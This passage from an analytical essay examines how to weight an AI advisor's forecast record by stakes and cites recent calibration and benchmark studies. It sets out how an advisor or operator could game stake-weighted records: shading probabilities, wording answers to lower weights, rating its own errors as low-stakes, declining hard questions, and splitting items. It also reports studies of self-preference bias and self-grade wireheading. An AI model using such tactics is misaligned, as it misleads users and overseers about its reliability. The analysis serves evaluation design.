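| Where the noise comes from | A few grave questions | A few finely balanced questions | A few disasters, which are partly luck |
| What the advisor can influence | The label, if the labeller reads the answer | The weight, if the scorer bases it on the advisor's reliability | The outcome, if people act on the advice |

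The timing matters most to someone who is about to rely on the advisor. Before the drug batch resolves, a scorer using stakes can report that 90 percent of the weight is still untested. A scorer using realized impact can't, because nobody knows yet which question will matter. Not knowing has one advantage, since the advisor can't save its best effort for the questions that will count.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

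A user who fears betrayal on a grave question should weight by stakes. Sobel's enemy tells the truth until a lie would do enough damage, so the record has to emphasize the questions where a trusted false answer would do the most harm. In this record, that is the question about the drug batch. Value of information gives it little weight because the pharmacist was already going to be careful, and realized impact gives it none because that care worked.

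Someone who wants to know whether an advisor has done more good than harm needs realized impact, preferably the part the advice caused. They should report it as a total of gains and losses instead of using it to weight accuracy. It is hard to find out what would have happened without the advice, but a simulation can show this. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) had ten language models manage the call centers of 14 fictional banks. Each model chose a plan, and the simulator replayed the same calls with and without it. In a separate conversation, every model forecast the effects of the same list of changes, such as cutting staff or adding an AI voice agent.

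Ranking the models by their plans didn't always give the same order as ranking them by their forecasts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash chose plans that each saved 5.3 percent of the cost of changing nothing, but DeepSeek's forecasts improved on a forecast of no effect by 62 percent and Qwen's by 55 percent. GPT-6 Luna forecast about as well as Claude Haiku 5.5, yet its plans saved only 0.7 percent, while Haiku was among the seven models whose plans saved 5 to 7 percent. Siddiqui works for a company, Afterflow, and the results depend on assumptions about how well voice agents and other changes work. Still, they suggest that benefit and accuracy should be separate figures.

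Weather forecasting gives similar evidence. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared a machine-learning model with a conventional one on several weather-dependent decisions. Better forecasts did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the models' ranking could change even between decisions that looked alike.

Value of information is the right measure for choosing which questions to ask. If the pharmacist, the organizers and the tenant shared one consultation with a perfect expert, they should ask about the rain, because the answer would save 5 units on average. The next most valuable answer, about the drug batch, would save only 0.2.

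*RehearsalBench* included choices of this kind. Before deciding, models could buy evidence, such as a pilot costing $15,000 per two weeks, with the price charged to their plan. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol bought about three items per run, and Haiku bought almost none. The leading models then predicted the share of callers who would hang up under their own plans to within 0.3 percentage points, while Haiku was off by 2.2. The evidence may have helped, but the models that bought it may already have been better forecasters.

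### Trying to use one weight for everything

A different advisor is best for each of the three purposes, but a single set of weights can put only one advisor first (barring ties). Combining the measures doesn't resolve this, because the result depends on how they are combined. Adding the three weights for each question puts X first, with a record of 0.121, multiplying them puts Y first, with 0.043, and averaging the three weighted records puts Z first, with 0.148.

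The purposes conflict only when the advisors have different strengths. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a study of how visible things are in AI-generated answers, illustrates this with two fictional systems. System A succeeds on 30 percent of open-ended questions and 90 percent of questions that name what they are about, while system B succeeds on 50 percent and 60 percent. A leads when open-ended questions have less than 60 percent of the weight, and B leads when they have more. The study also notes that if A were better on both kinds of question, no shared weights could put B ahead. In the three-advisor table, each advisor is the best on one question, so suitable weights can put any of them first.

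For the same reason, it is useful to publish the record under several weightings. Z beats Y by both stakes and realized impact, so Z beats Y under any blend of those two sets of weights. A reader who has no use for value of information can therefore rule out Y without deciding how to blend the other two. The comparison must use the same weights for both advisors. X's records range from 0.069 to 0.346 and Z's from 0.034 to 0.245, but a reader can't tell from these overlapping ranges which advisor is better under any particular weighting. The scorer should justify the set of weightings before seeing the results, because otherwise the scorer could choose a set that favors one advisor.

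If the operator trains its advisor to improve the record, even the purpose of reducing harm may call for weights that differ from the harm itself. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a test designer who chooses weights and an AI lab that then decides where to spend effort. For a single item, the best scoring weight is

scoring weight = w × x / (x + r × s)

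where w is the item's value to society, x is how readily effort improves the result, s is the noise in the score, and r is how strongly the lab dislikes risk. Suppose one kind of question is worth 100 and another 10, x is 1 for both, and r × s is 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The scoring weights are then 20 and 8, so a ratio of ten to one shrinks to 2.5 to one. Noise matters here because a cautious lab invests less when luck may hide the improvement. The result concerns how to steer an operator's effort, and someone choosing between finished advisors would have no reason to shrink the weights.

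### Scores that cover every payoff

The scorer could also try to avoid choosing payoffs by asking for forecasts that serve every user well. A good Brier score doesn't guarantee that. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) describes an event that happens half the time and a forecaster who answers only 0 or 1 and is right 80 percent of the time. The forecaster's average Brier loss is 0.2, lower than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

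Suppose a user must bet every round. A bet on the event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Always betting on the event earns an average of 0.4 per round, and following the forecaster earns 0.3. Following the forecaster earns less because the event still happens 20 percent of the time when the forecaster answers 0, and this user should bet on the event whenever its chance is above 10 percent. In this example, the forecaster helps users with thresholds between 20 and 80 percent and harms those outside that range.

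Language models can produce the same mismatch. *Probability Contracts* (2026) averaged the probabilities a model gave when asked the same question in two ways. Averaging guarantees an expected Brier loss no higher than that of picking one of the two answers at random. But in 3 of 20 combinations of model and error cost, averaging led to costlier decisions. In all three, referring every case to someone else would have cost less than either policy.

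Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a forecaster can score as well as a constant forecast of the event's overall rate on any one bounded proper scoring rule and still score much worse than it on another. Their alternative, the U-calibration error, is the largest shortfall across all decisions with payoffs between −1 and 1. The shortfall for a decision is how much less a user would have earned in total by trusting the forecasts than by always acting on the overall rate, which is known only afterwards. A scorer can estimate the U-calibration error to within a factor of two by checking only users who switch action at a single threshold.

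They also give a forecasting method that keeps the expected error below a constant times √T over T questions, even if an adversary fixed all the outcomes in advance. The average shortfall per question therefore shrinks toward zero as the record grows, whatever the user's payoffs are.

This guarantee assumes that the user has the same payoffs in every round, which is a serious limitation for a record that mixes parcels with drug interactions. It doesn't determine how much a drug question should count compared with a parcel question. Scaling all the payoffs to fit the gravest question doesn't solve this. Over 10,000 questions, √T is 100, so the guarantee allows a total shortfall of around 100 units (ignoring the constant). One grave mistake can add at most 2 units to the shortfall on that scale, so the guarantee could still hold despite the mistake, which would also barely change a plain average.

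The comparison with the overall rate is also a lenient test. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) notes that a forecaster can have no U-calibration error and still be miscalibrated, meaning that events given a 30 percent chance don't happen 30 percent of the time. A stricter test uses swap regret, which is what the user would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they took it, such as leaving the umbrella at home every day they carried it. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) discusses a measure, introduced by Hu and Wu, that takes the largest swap regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. For users with only two possible actions, the strict and lenient tests differ by at most a factor of two, so the stricter test matters mainly for users with three or more.

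Meeting the stricter standard through calibration requires more data. According to *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024), the best known calibration methods had errors that grew as T^(2/3), where T is the number of questions. For 10,000 questions, T^(2/3) is about 464, compared with 100 for √T.

#### Omniprediction

Omniprediction applies a similar idea to training. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proposes training one predictor and converting its output separately for each way of counting losses. The conversion treats the predicted probability as true and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. In an example from *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024), a retailer must decide how much to stock while the wholesale price changes daily. During training, the forecaster knows the general form of the retailer's loss but not the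 price. An omnipredictor lets the retailer insert each day's price without training a new model.

The guarantee is that, for every loss in a chosen family, the result will be almost as good as that of the best rule in a chosen comparison group, so it is worth little if every rule in the group is poor. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) recounts that the original work showed that efficient methods exist for all convex losses. Losses that jump at a threshold, which arise whenever a user switches abruptly from one action to another, are harder to cover. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) explains that a fixed list of thresholds can't account for every place where a jump might occur.

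A simpler version corrects an advisor's probabilities after the fact. Suppose an event happened on 7 of the 10 questions where the advisor said 0.6, but on only 5 of the 10 where it said 0.7. Because the event became rarer as the forecast rose, a method called Pool Adjacent Violators merges the two groups and replaces both forecasts with 12/20, or 0.6. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that this gives an omnipredictor relative to corrections that preserve the order of the forecasts. A user with any threshold can then rely on the corrected numbers if future questions resemble the past ones.

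Both approaches deal with uncertainty about what a user will do with a probability, but the scorer must still decide how much each question counts.

### Whether AI rankings change with the weights

Recent evaluations mostly report stable rankings, but many changed the weights only slightly or reweighted parts of a score instead of questions. *FinTrace* (2026) ranked 13 models on long financial tasks using nine metrics. Dropping any one metric reversed the order of at most about one of the 78 pairs of models and left the top three unchanged. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tried four other ways of combining factual checks with experts' ratings. OpenAI's o3 stayed at about 61 to 62 points, Gemini at 51 to 52 and Claude at 39.

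*LivingArena* (2026) has models question one another. GPT-5.5 ranked first under all five weightings of asking relative to answering, but the middle ranks changed. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models ranked highest under every composite score tested, but the order of the top three depended on the weights.

These results are less reassuring for consequence weights, which can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI safety checks on cancer treatment recommendations, gives its largest weight, 0.30, to the error of approving an unsupported therapy. The ranking stayed the same when each weight moved by 0.05, but that changes the largest weight by only a sixth.

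Evaluations that reweighted questions or cases had more varied results. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared counting all 160 questions equally with counting all 11 topics equally. The two rankings of models had a correlation of 0.93 for accuracy (1 means the same order) but only 0.57 for how evenly that accuracy was spread across countries. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests models on spotting illicit transactions, uses weights to make a small sample represent a much larger collection. On one collection, the weights changed which model came first, and the weighted and unweighted rankings had a correlation of 0.64. On another, the correlation was 0.94. These weights correct for sampling and don't express harm, but they use the same arithmetic as consequence weights.

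*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored 23 models on 1,367 real events, 76 percent of them about sports. The main patterns held when the researchers balanced the categories. Changing the measure had more effect. Among the five models they highlighted, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked third by Brier loss, first by calibration and second by the return from betting on its forecasts.

A ranking can also stay the same because the weights could barely have changed it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gave weights of 3, 2 and 1 to questions about life safety, compliance and general matters. The weights raised the average error rate by about 4 percent and could have raised it by at most about 17 percent. In 87 of 95 runs, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Errors were therefore only slightly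 more common on safety questions, if at all.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rated the severity of answers from 21 open-weight models on 10,000 questions and found that models with the same accuracy differed substantially in how serious their errors were. It rated the wrong answers rather than the stakes of the questions, so a record weighted only by stakes would miss much of this difference.

Changes near the top of a ranking may also be noise. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated how many models share the top tier on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. It found 13 when it resampled tasks individually and 4 when it accounted for similarities between tasks from the same software project. If 13 models are practically tied, a new set of weights could easily reorder them without revealing anything about the models.

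The clearest reversal comes from weather forecasts. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022, in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). The physics-based model generally came first when they scored only the records that occurred, but it did considerably worse than all three AI models on longer-range forecasts under Taggart's method, which also counts false alarms.

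The physics-based model predicted heat records too often, at 1.5 times the rate they happened, and missed 47 percent of them. Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted them too rarely, at 0.38 times the rate they happened, and missed 73 percent. Taggart's method isn't neutral between these mistakes either, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as an equally large miss. The physics-based model might still be the better choice for a city that would much rather evacuate needlessly than be caught unprepared.

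## How an advisor or its operator can shape the stake labels

Advisors X, Y and Z did not change their answers, yet each came first under one of the three weightings. Anyone who influences the weights can therefore change a ranking without improving any answers. Lowering every label by the same proportion has no effect, because the gap between the weighted and plain records depends on the covariance of weight and loss. A record looks better when weight moves from questions with large losses to questions with small ones.

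Intentionally or not, an advisor can shift the stake labels through what it writes and which questions it answers, and an operator can shift them through how it designs the scoring.

### A weight that responds to the answer

Suppose the labeller reads the advisor's reply and gives a question weight 4 if the advisor puts the chance of harm above 0.3, and weight 1 otherwise. A likely harm seems to deserve more attention than an unlikely one, so the scheme looks sensible.

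Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.5. If the advisor reports 0.5, its expected Brier loss is 0.25 and its expected weighted loss is 4 × 0.25 = 1.00. If it reports 0.3, its expected Brier loss rises to (0.3 − 0.5)² + 0.25 = 0.29, but the weight falls from 4 to 1, so its expected weighted loss is 0.29, less than a third of the loss for the accurate answer.

Replacing the cut-off with a smooth rule can make matters worse. Suppose the weight is 1 + 3q for an answer of q, so that it rises gradually from 1 to 4. An honest answer of 0.5 then has an expected weighted loss of 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The expected weighted loss keeps falling as the answer falls, to a minimum of 0.50 when the advisor says that harm is impossible. Near the honest answer, lowering the answer slightly hardly changes the expected Brier loss but steadily reduces the weight.

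These figures are totals, but a record is an average, so the weight also counts in the denominator. If every question in the record were like this one, the weights would cancel. An advisor that always said 0.5 would have an expected record of 0.25 and one that always said 0.3 would have 0.29, so honesty would win. The incentive to shade the answer returns when the questions differ. Here the record holds ten other questions, each with weight 1:

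| Average loss on the other ten | Expected record after saying 0.5 | Expected record after saying 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.107 | 0.072 |
| 0.20 | 0.214 | 0.208 |
| 0.40 | 0.357 | 0.390 |

Each question moves the record towards its own loss, and a heavier question moves it more. In a long record, saying 0.3 helps the advisor if the other losses average less than about 0.24. Above that level, the advisor gains from the heavy weight, because even a coin toss is better than its usual performance.

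An advisor with a poor record may therefore exaggerate the chance of harm. Suppose its ten other losses average 0.40 and the true chance of harm is 0.2. If it answers honestly, its expected average loss is 0.378. If it says 0.31, its answer is slightly less accurate, but the question's weight rises to 4 and the expected average loss falls to 0.335. Under this scheme, strong advisors do better by understating uncertain dangers, and weak advisors by overstating the danger in questions they find easy.

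### Making a matter sound minor

The advisor can also change a question's weight without changing the probability it gives. For example, a tenant asks whether a crack in the balcony will widen before spring. The advisor says there is a 50 percent chance and adds that such cracks are usually cosmetic. If that remark leads the labeller to choose a mild label, the advisor has reduced the weight without making its forecast less accurate.

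Conversely, an advisor can raise the weight on questions whose answers are nearly certain. It might describe at length how a faulty phone battery can start a fire, then give a 1 percent chance that the user's battery is faulty. A labeller swayed by the description would put a heavy weight on a question with almost no expected loss.

Hiding the current reply from the labeller prevents both, but only for the first question in a conversation, because the advisor's earlier replies are part of the context for later questions. If the tenant accepts that the crack is cosmetic and asks which filler to buy, the labeller sees a question about filler. But the real stakes may have risen, because a reassured tenant is more likely to invite ten guests onto the balcony.

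### Advisors that label their own questions

An advisor can shape the stake labels most directly by supplying them itself. If it mistakes the start of a stroke for a tension headache, it will probably also label the question low-stakes, so its worst answer gets one of the lowest weights.

Some evidence suggests that language models underrate the risks of their own conduct. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate how risky or correct various actions were, presenting the same action either in a new conversation or as something the model had just done. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it was their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code written in response to a malicious instruction when it was presented as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of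 leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. The effect was much stronger when the action appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, and strongest when the model had actually produced it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a similar pattern for factual errors. Models more often named and rejected a wrong claim when it came from an outside source than when the identical words came from their own reasoning. Both findings suggest that the leniency comes at least partly from how models process a conversation, and so could arise without the model planning to look good.

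Other studies concern the quality of answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four companies answer 620 real questions from American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight did this, including some whose answers were among the weakest. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly.

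Judges can favour their own answers even when the criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas. Some judges were over 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed such a criterion if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100. Judgements about emergency referrals were among the most affected, which is worrying for stake labels because a heavy weight matters most in those cases. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, judges were also somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family of models.

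Not all models show this bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed no measurable bias either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down the most. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices by five older models between descriptions written by people and by AI. The models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the chooser's habits, a difference that could easily be chance. The study would very probably have detected a gap of five points.

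Żatuchin instead found that all five models shared a strong preference for GPT-4's product descriptions. They chose these over human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people did so 36 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the calculations use public data. If the result extends to stake labels, using another company's model to assign them may leave much of the bias in place.

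Some apparent favouritism may also be consistency, since a model that believes a certain drug is best will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly. The distinction hardly matters for a stake label, because a sincere mistake lowers the weight as much as a biased one. Even mild leniency can have a large effect. Under NOHARM's current weights, moving a question from severe to moderate divides its weight by three, and moving it from moderate to mild divides it by eight.

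None of these experiments had a model rate the stakes of a question whose answer would count toward the model's own record. The risk ratings that Khullar and colleagues collected come closest.

### Decisions with results that nobody sees

A question that never resolves has, in effect, a weight of zero. For example, a manufacturer might ask whether a new child seat will pass its crash test. The advisor thinks the chance is 50 percent, so with a weight of 100 it would expect a weighted loss of 25. If it persuades the manufacturer to abandon the design, nobody runs the test and the advisor's record doesn't change. The record therefore can't show whether abandoning the design was wise.

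Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks what an observer can learn when results go missing in this way and both parties manage their records. The parties are a decision-maker and an adviser, such as a government and its opposition, rather than two advisors answering the same questions. In every round, the decision-maker picks an option and the adviser recommends one, but only the chosen option produces a visible result. One party knows everything the other knows, plus something that would improve the choice. The observer has to work out which party knows more, and each party cares only about being judged the better informed.

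Babichenko mainly considers scoring tests, which give each round a number and base the verdict on the average. If both parties commit at the same time, such a test can identify the better-informed one in the long run. With two options, the decision-maker gains the value of the result if the adviser recommended the same option and loses that value otherwise. The decision-maker therefore tries to choose the option the adviser recommends, while the adviser tries to avoid a match.

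In this test, the value of the result serves as the weight, and the decision-maker controls it by choosing an option. Suppose both parties know that one option yields 9 and the other yields 1. If the decision-maker always took the better option, the adviser would always recommend the worse one, and the decision-maker would lose 9 points a round. The decision-maker protects its score by taking the better option only one time in ten. The adviser then gains nothing from either recommendation, but the public gets an average of 1.8 per round instead of 9.

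Other scoring tests have the same flaw. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test can always identify the better-informed party and also guarantee more than half of the benefit of good decisions. Choosing at random already guarantees half. If one party moves first and the other responds, no scoring test can identify the better-informed party in general. For example, when the decision-maker moves first and picks the safe option, the adviser may know that the risky one was better but can't prove it, a gap that the manufacturer's crash test also leaves.

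These results make the deliberately extreme assumption that the parties don't care about the decision itself. They also assume that the parties reveal only their choices. Babichenko notes that if both parties forecast the result of the chosen option, comparing their squared errors can identify the better-informed one. This is encouraging for records of Brier losses, but the comparison needs two parties forecasting the same events, and an operator that publishes a record of its own advisor's questions supplies only one.

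### Declining the hard questions

An advisor can also keep a loss out of its record by refusing to answer. An honest forecast of an event with chance p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), so answering tends to raise the advisor's average loss whenever p(1 − p) is above the current average. An advisor with an average loss of 0.05 would score better by declining every question where the chance is between about 5 and 95 percent, which includes most of the questions people want help with.

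When severe questions carry more weight, an advisor can greatly lower its average loss by declining a few of them. Suppose an advisor is asked ten mild questions at weight 1 and six severe ones at weight 24. If its loss is 0.60 on two of the severe questions and 0.05 on all the others, its weighted average loss is 0.22. Had it declined those two, the average would be 0.05.

Referring people to a professional is often good advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Anthropic reports that Claude appropriately acknowledged its limits on high-stakes questions, such as those about medication doses, infant care or immigration, and recommended human help. But some people said they were using AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. If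 an advisor turns these people away, an average over answered questions leaves out the harm to them. A refusal meant to help them also affects that average in the same way as one meant to protect the advisor's score.

### Categories and cut-offs

Operators influence the labels in a different way, by deciding what they mean before labelling starts. In the guidance study, a version of Claude also graded the conversations for sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) and found it in 9 percent of them overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic directed its training at relationships, where the number of sycophantic conversations was largest. Ranking by rate would have put spirituality first, and ranking by stakes might have favoured health or law. Anthropic's choice was reasonable and openly explained, but another operator could look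 at the results first and then choose the ranking that suited its product.

An advisor or its operator can also change which questions count as high stakes by choosing the cut-off score. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated the risk of 998,481 actions by AI agents, such as running code or sending a message, from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (the action could cause substantial harm). Anthropic grouped similar actions and published the average score of each group. Its five examples of high-risk groups scored 6.0, 4.8, 4.4, 3.6 and 3.6. If "high stakes" began at 5, only the first group would qualify, which would leave out moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories (4.8) and responding to fires (3.6). Three groups would qualify at 4, and all five at 3.5.

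The scale does not specify where the line should go. Anthropic deliberately left the levels between 1 and 10 without strict definitions so that Claude could take unforeseen considerations into account. Anthropic also warns that the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any single number, but assigning a consequence weight requires interpreting a single number.

The study also contains a labelling error that makes the agents look more supervised than they were. Claude judged that 73 percent of the actions had a human involved in some way. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic disclosed this and treats the figure as an upper limit. The error gives no sign of manipulation, since Anthropic was describing how people use agents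 rather than scoring Claude. But it shows that a developer's model can misjudge its own work in the developer's favor across a very large set of labels. Such errors are hard to find because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of the underlying material.

### Splitting, bundling and leaving out

An operator can change the weights without changing any definition, by deciding what counts as one question. For example, a family about to buy a house asks whether it will need major repairs within a year. The advisor says this is unlikely, but the foundations fail, and the loss is 0.60 on a question with weight 24. The other 20 questions in the record are mild, with a loss of 0.05 each.

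The operator could instead enter six questions, about the roof, wiring, boiler, drains, windows and foundations. Suppose the advisor's loss is 0.05 on each of the first five and 0.60 on the foundations. A labeller who sees six separate repair questions may call each one mild. The operator could also label the whole purchase as grave and give all six questions a weight of 24, so that the small losses on the first five bring down the average.

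| How the operator enters the house | Record |
|---|---|
| One grave question | 0.350 |
| Six mild questions | 0.071 |
| Six questions that share the grave label | 0.130 |

Both changes make the record look better, even though splitting lowers the weight on the house from 24 to 6 and bundling raises it to 144. The choice of what to count as one item can also shift weights unintentionally. Anthropic's agent study sampled individual actions, so a programming task with hundreds of small edits counted far more than a task finished in one step, which Anthropic lists as a limitation.

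The last decision is which questions to include in the record. An operator might include only those that resolve within a month, to avoid a longer wait for outcomes. That would keep questions about parcels and rain but exclude most questions about pensions, surgery and house foundations. Privacy protections can have a similar effect. The agent study left out groups of actions that too few customers had performed, so its results omitted rare uses whether or not they were dangerous.

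The mix of subjects matters too, because grave conversations are a small part of ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 40 percent concerned technical work such as software development, which carried little risk of disempowering people, for instance by distorting their view of reality. The study estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for such distortion. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about eight. A sample drawn mainly from programmers might contain almost none, and weighting cannot make up for cases missing from the sample.

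### When one party sets the real stakes

The cases so far mostly change the labels and leave the underlying decisions as they were. Atakan and colleagues analyse a relationship in which one party chooses the actual stakes. In their leading example, a manufacturer knows whether demand is high or low and recommends a price to a retailer. The manufacturer doesn't know whether the retailer shares its aims or prefers a higher price, but it sees what the retailer did after each round. The party choosing the stakes can be either the manufacturer or the retailer, and it divides a fixed total over the rounds, for instance by setting the size of each delivery.

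The party of doubtful loyalty in this model is the one receiving the advice. The retailer's bias, b, is the distance between the price it would like and the price the manufacturer would like, on a scale where the two states of demand are 0 and 1. A biased retailer can choose its own favourite price now, but it then reveals itself and gets no useful advice later. Without advice, it has to guess between two equally likely states, at a cost of 1/4 times the later stakes. If it follows the manufacturer's wishes for now, it gives up b² times the current stakes. The two costs are equal when

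next round's stakes = 4b² × this round's stakes

Under the arrangement that suits both parties best when the retailer's reputation is poor, a bias of b = 1 makes the stakes quadruple each round, so the shares over three rounds are 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21. A larger bias makes the stakes grow faster, and b = 1.5 gives shares of 1/91, 9/91 and 81/91. If b is below 1/2, the stakes shrink each round.

Starting with small stakes doesn't expose every biased retailer. If b = 1 and the manufacturer is initially only 20 percent confident that the retailer is loyal, a biased retailer cooperates with probabilities that raise that confidence to 25 percent after one cooperative round and 50 percent after two. If the retailer cooperates in both rounds, the final round, which carries 16/21 of the stakes, begins with an even chance that the retailer will pursue its own interest. The manufacturer accepts this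 risk because exposing a biased retailer early would end a relationship that still benefits both of them.

Much of this doesn't carry over to an AI advisor, where the doubt is about the party giving advice. The factor of 4b² comes from a listener's fear of losing information, and an advisor has no such fear. Atakan and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the stakes, so nobody can mislabel them. Stakes that rise over time could help a disloyal advisor, since the enemy in Sobel's model tells the truth until the stakes are high enough to make lying worthwhile.

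The party that controls the stakes can have good reason to leave most of them until late, so the early record covers little of what matters. In the model, the parties have tested only 5/21 of the total stakes after two of the three rounds. An operator that releases its advisor for minor tasks first and serious ones later will produce the same pattern, even if its only motive is caution.

### Intent and training

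An advisor can acquire most of these habits without any plan to deceive. An operator who trains a model on its weighted record, or keeps the version with the best record, favours any behaviour that improves that record.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, demonstrated this with two small models that graded their own work. When the grade served as the reward in training, one model learned to give itself nearly full marks for summaries that scored about 0.05 out of 1 on an outside measure. When training rewarded the outside measure instead, its summaries scored about 0.20. In a third version, the model graded itself but the grade did not affect the reward. Its grades were too high by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they counted. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, which the reward made worse.

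Stake labels could drift in the same way. Training on total weighted loss would favour the lowest label for every question. Training on a weighted average would favour low labels where losses tend to be large and high labels where they tend to be small. This would be harder to notice because the labels as a whole could look balanced. Larger models might resist this pressure or respond to it more subtly, and the experiment can't show which.

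The operator's ways of shaping the labels depend on people's decisions, so training the advisor can't produce them. The operator can also shape the labels without bad intent, as with the sampling and privacy rules. Bad intent becomes the more likely explanation when the operator treats questions differently according to their losses, for instance by splitting only the questions its advisor got wrong.

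| Route | Can training alone produce it? | Closest observation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling its own questions | Yes, if the labels affect the reward | Models rated their own actions as less risky (Khullar and colleagues) and inflated grades that set their reward (Africa and Ting) |
| Wording the answer | Yes, if the labeller reads it | Only a possibility so far |
| Steering towards unseen results | Yes, if unresolved questions cost nothing | Simple simulated agents manipulated a choice between two urns |
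| Declining hard questions | Yes, if refusals cost nothing | Frontier models declined more often when told that errors cost more |
| Choosing categories and cut-offs | No | A developer's model rated risk on a loosely defined scale, with no sign of manipulation |
| Splitting and bundling | No | Sampling by action overcounted long tasks by accident |
| Choosing which questions enter | No | Privacy rules removed rare uses |

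## What happened in fields where the scored party supplied the weights

Most of the evidence that AI systems or their operators can distort stake labels comes from small experiments. Banks and health insurers have faced a similar temptation for years, because large sums depend on the figures they supply. Regulators use banks' risk figures to decide how much capital each bank needs, and insurers' illness figures to decide how much each insurer receives.

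### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Regulators require it in proportion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the sum of its loans after each is multiplied by a risk weight. If the requirement is 8 percent, a €100 loan needs €8 of capital at a risk weight of 100 percent and €4 at 50 percent. Lower risk weights therefore raise the bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, just as changing certain weights can improve a weighted record.

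The first Basel agreement, in 1988, set international standards for bank capital and fixed the weights for broad groups of loans. Banks could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in each group. From 2007, Basel II let banks calculate the weights from their own models, once supervisors had approved those models. The most important input is the probability that the borrower will default within a year.

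Germany's phased introduction of the change made it unusually easy to study. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used records from 1,603 German banks, 45 of which adopted the new approach. These 45 moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the same bank therefore reported estimates both for loans whose capital requirements depended on those estimates and for loans whose requirements did not.

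The researchers compared different banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year. These estimates should be similar, because a company's chance of default doesn't depend on which bank makes the estimate. But estimates that affected the capital requirement were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that didn't.

Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with the defaults that followed. This table shows the results for loans under the new approach, with the capital needed for each €100 of unsecured lending:

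| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate divided by reported chance | Capital using reported chances | Capital using actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 percent | about 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 percent | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4 to 1.1 percent | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1 percent | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. Most of the increase would have come from the loans that looked safest. The risk-weight formula is steepest at low default probabilities, so understating the probability slightly reduces required capital most there. An auditor of stake labels could likewise start with the boundary between mild and moderate, where NOHARM's weights change by the largest factor.

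### Mistakes, optimism and intent

The low estimates don't prove that anyone lied. Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging outright fraud, and they discuss several other explanations. In one, the bank most optimistic about a company offers it the best terms and wins its business. That bank's loans would then have low estimates even if every bank had been sincere.

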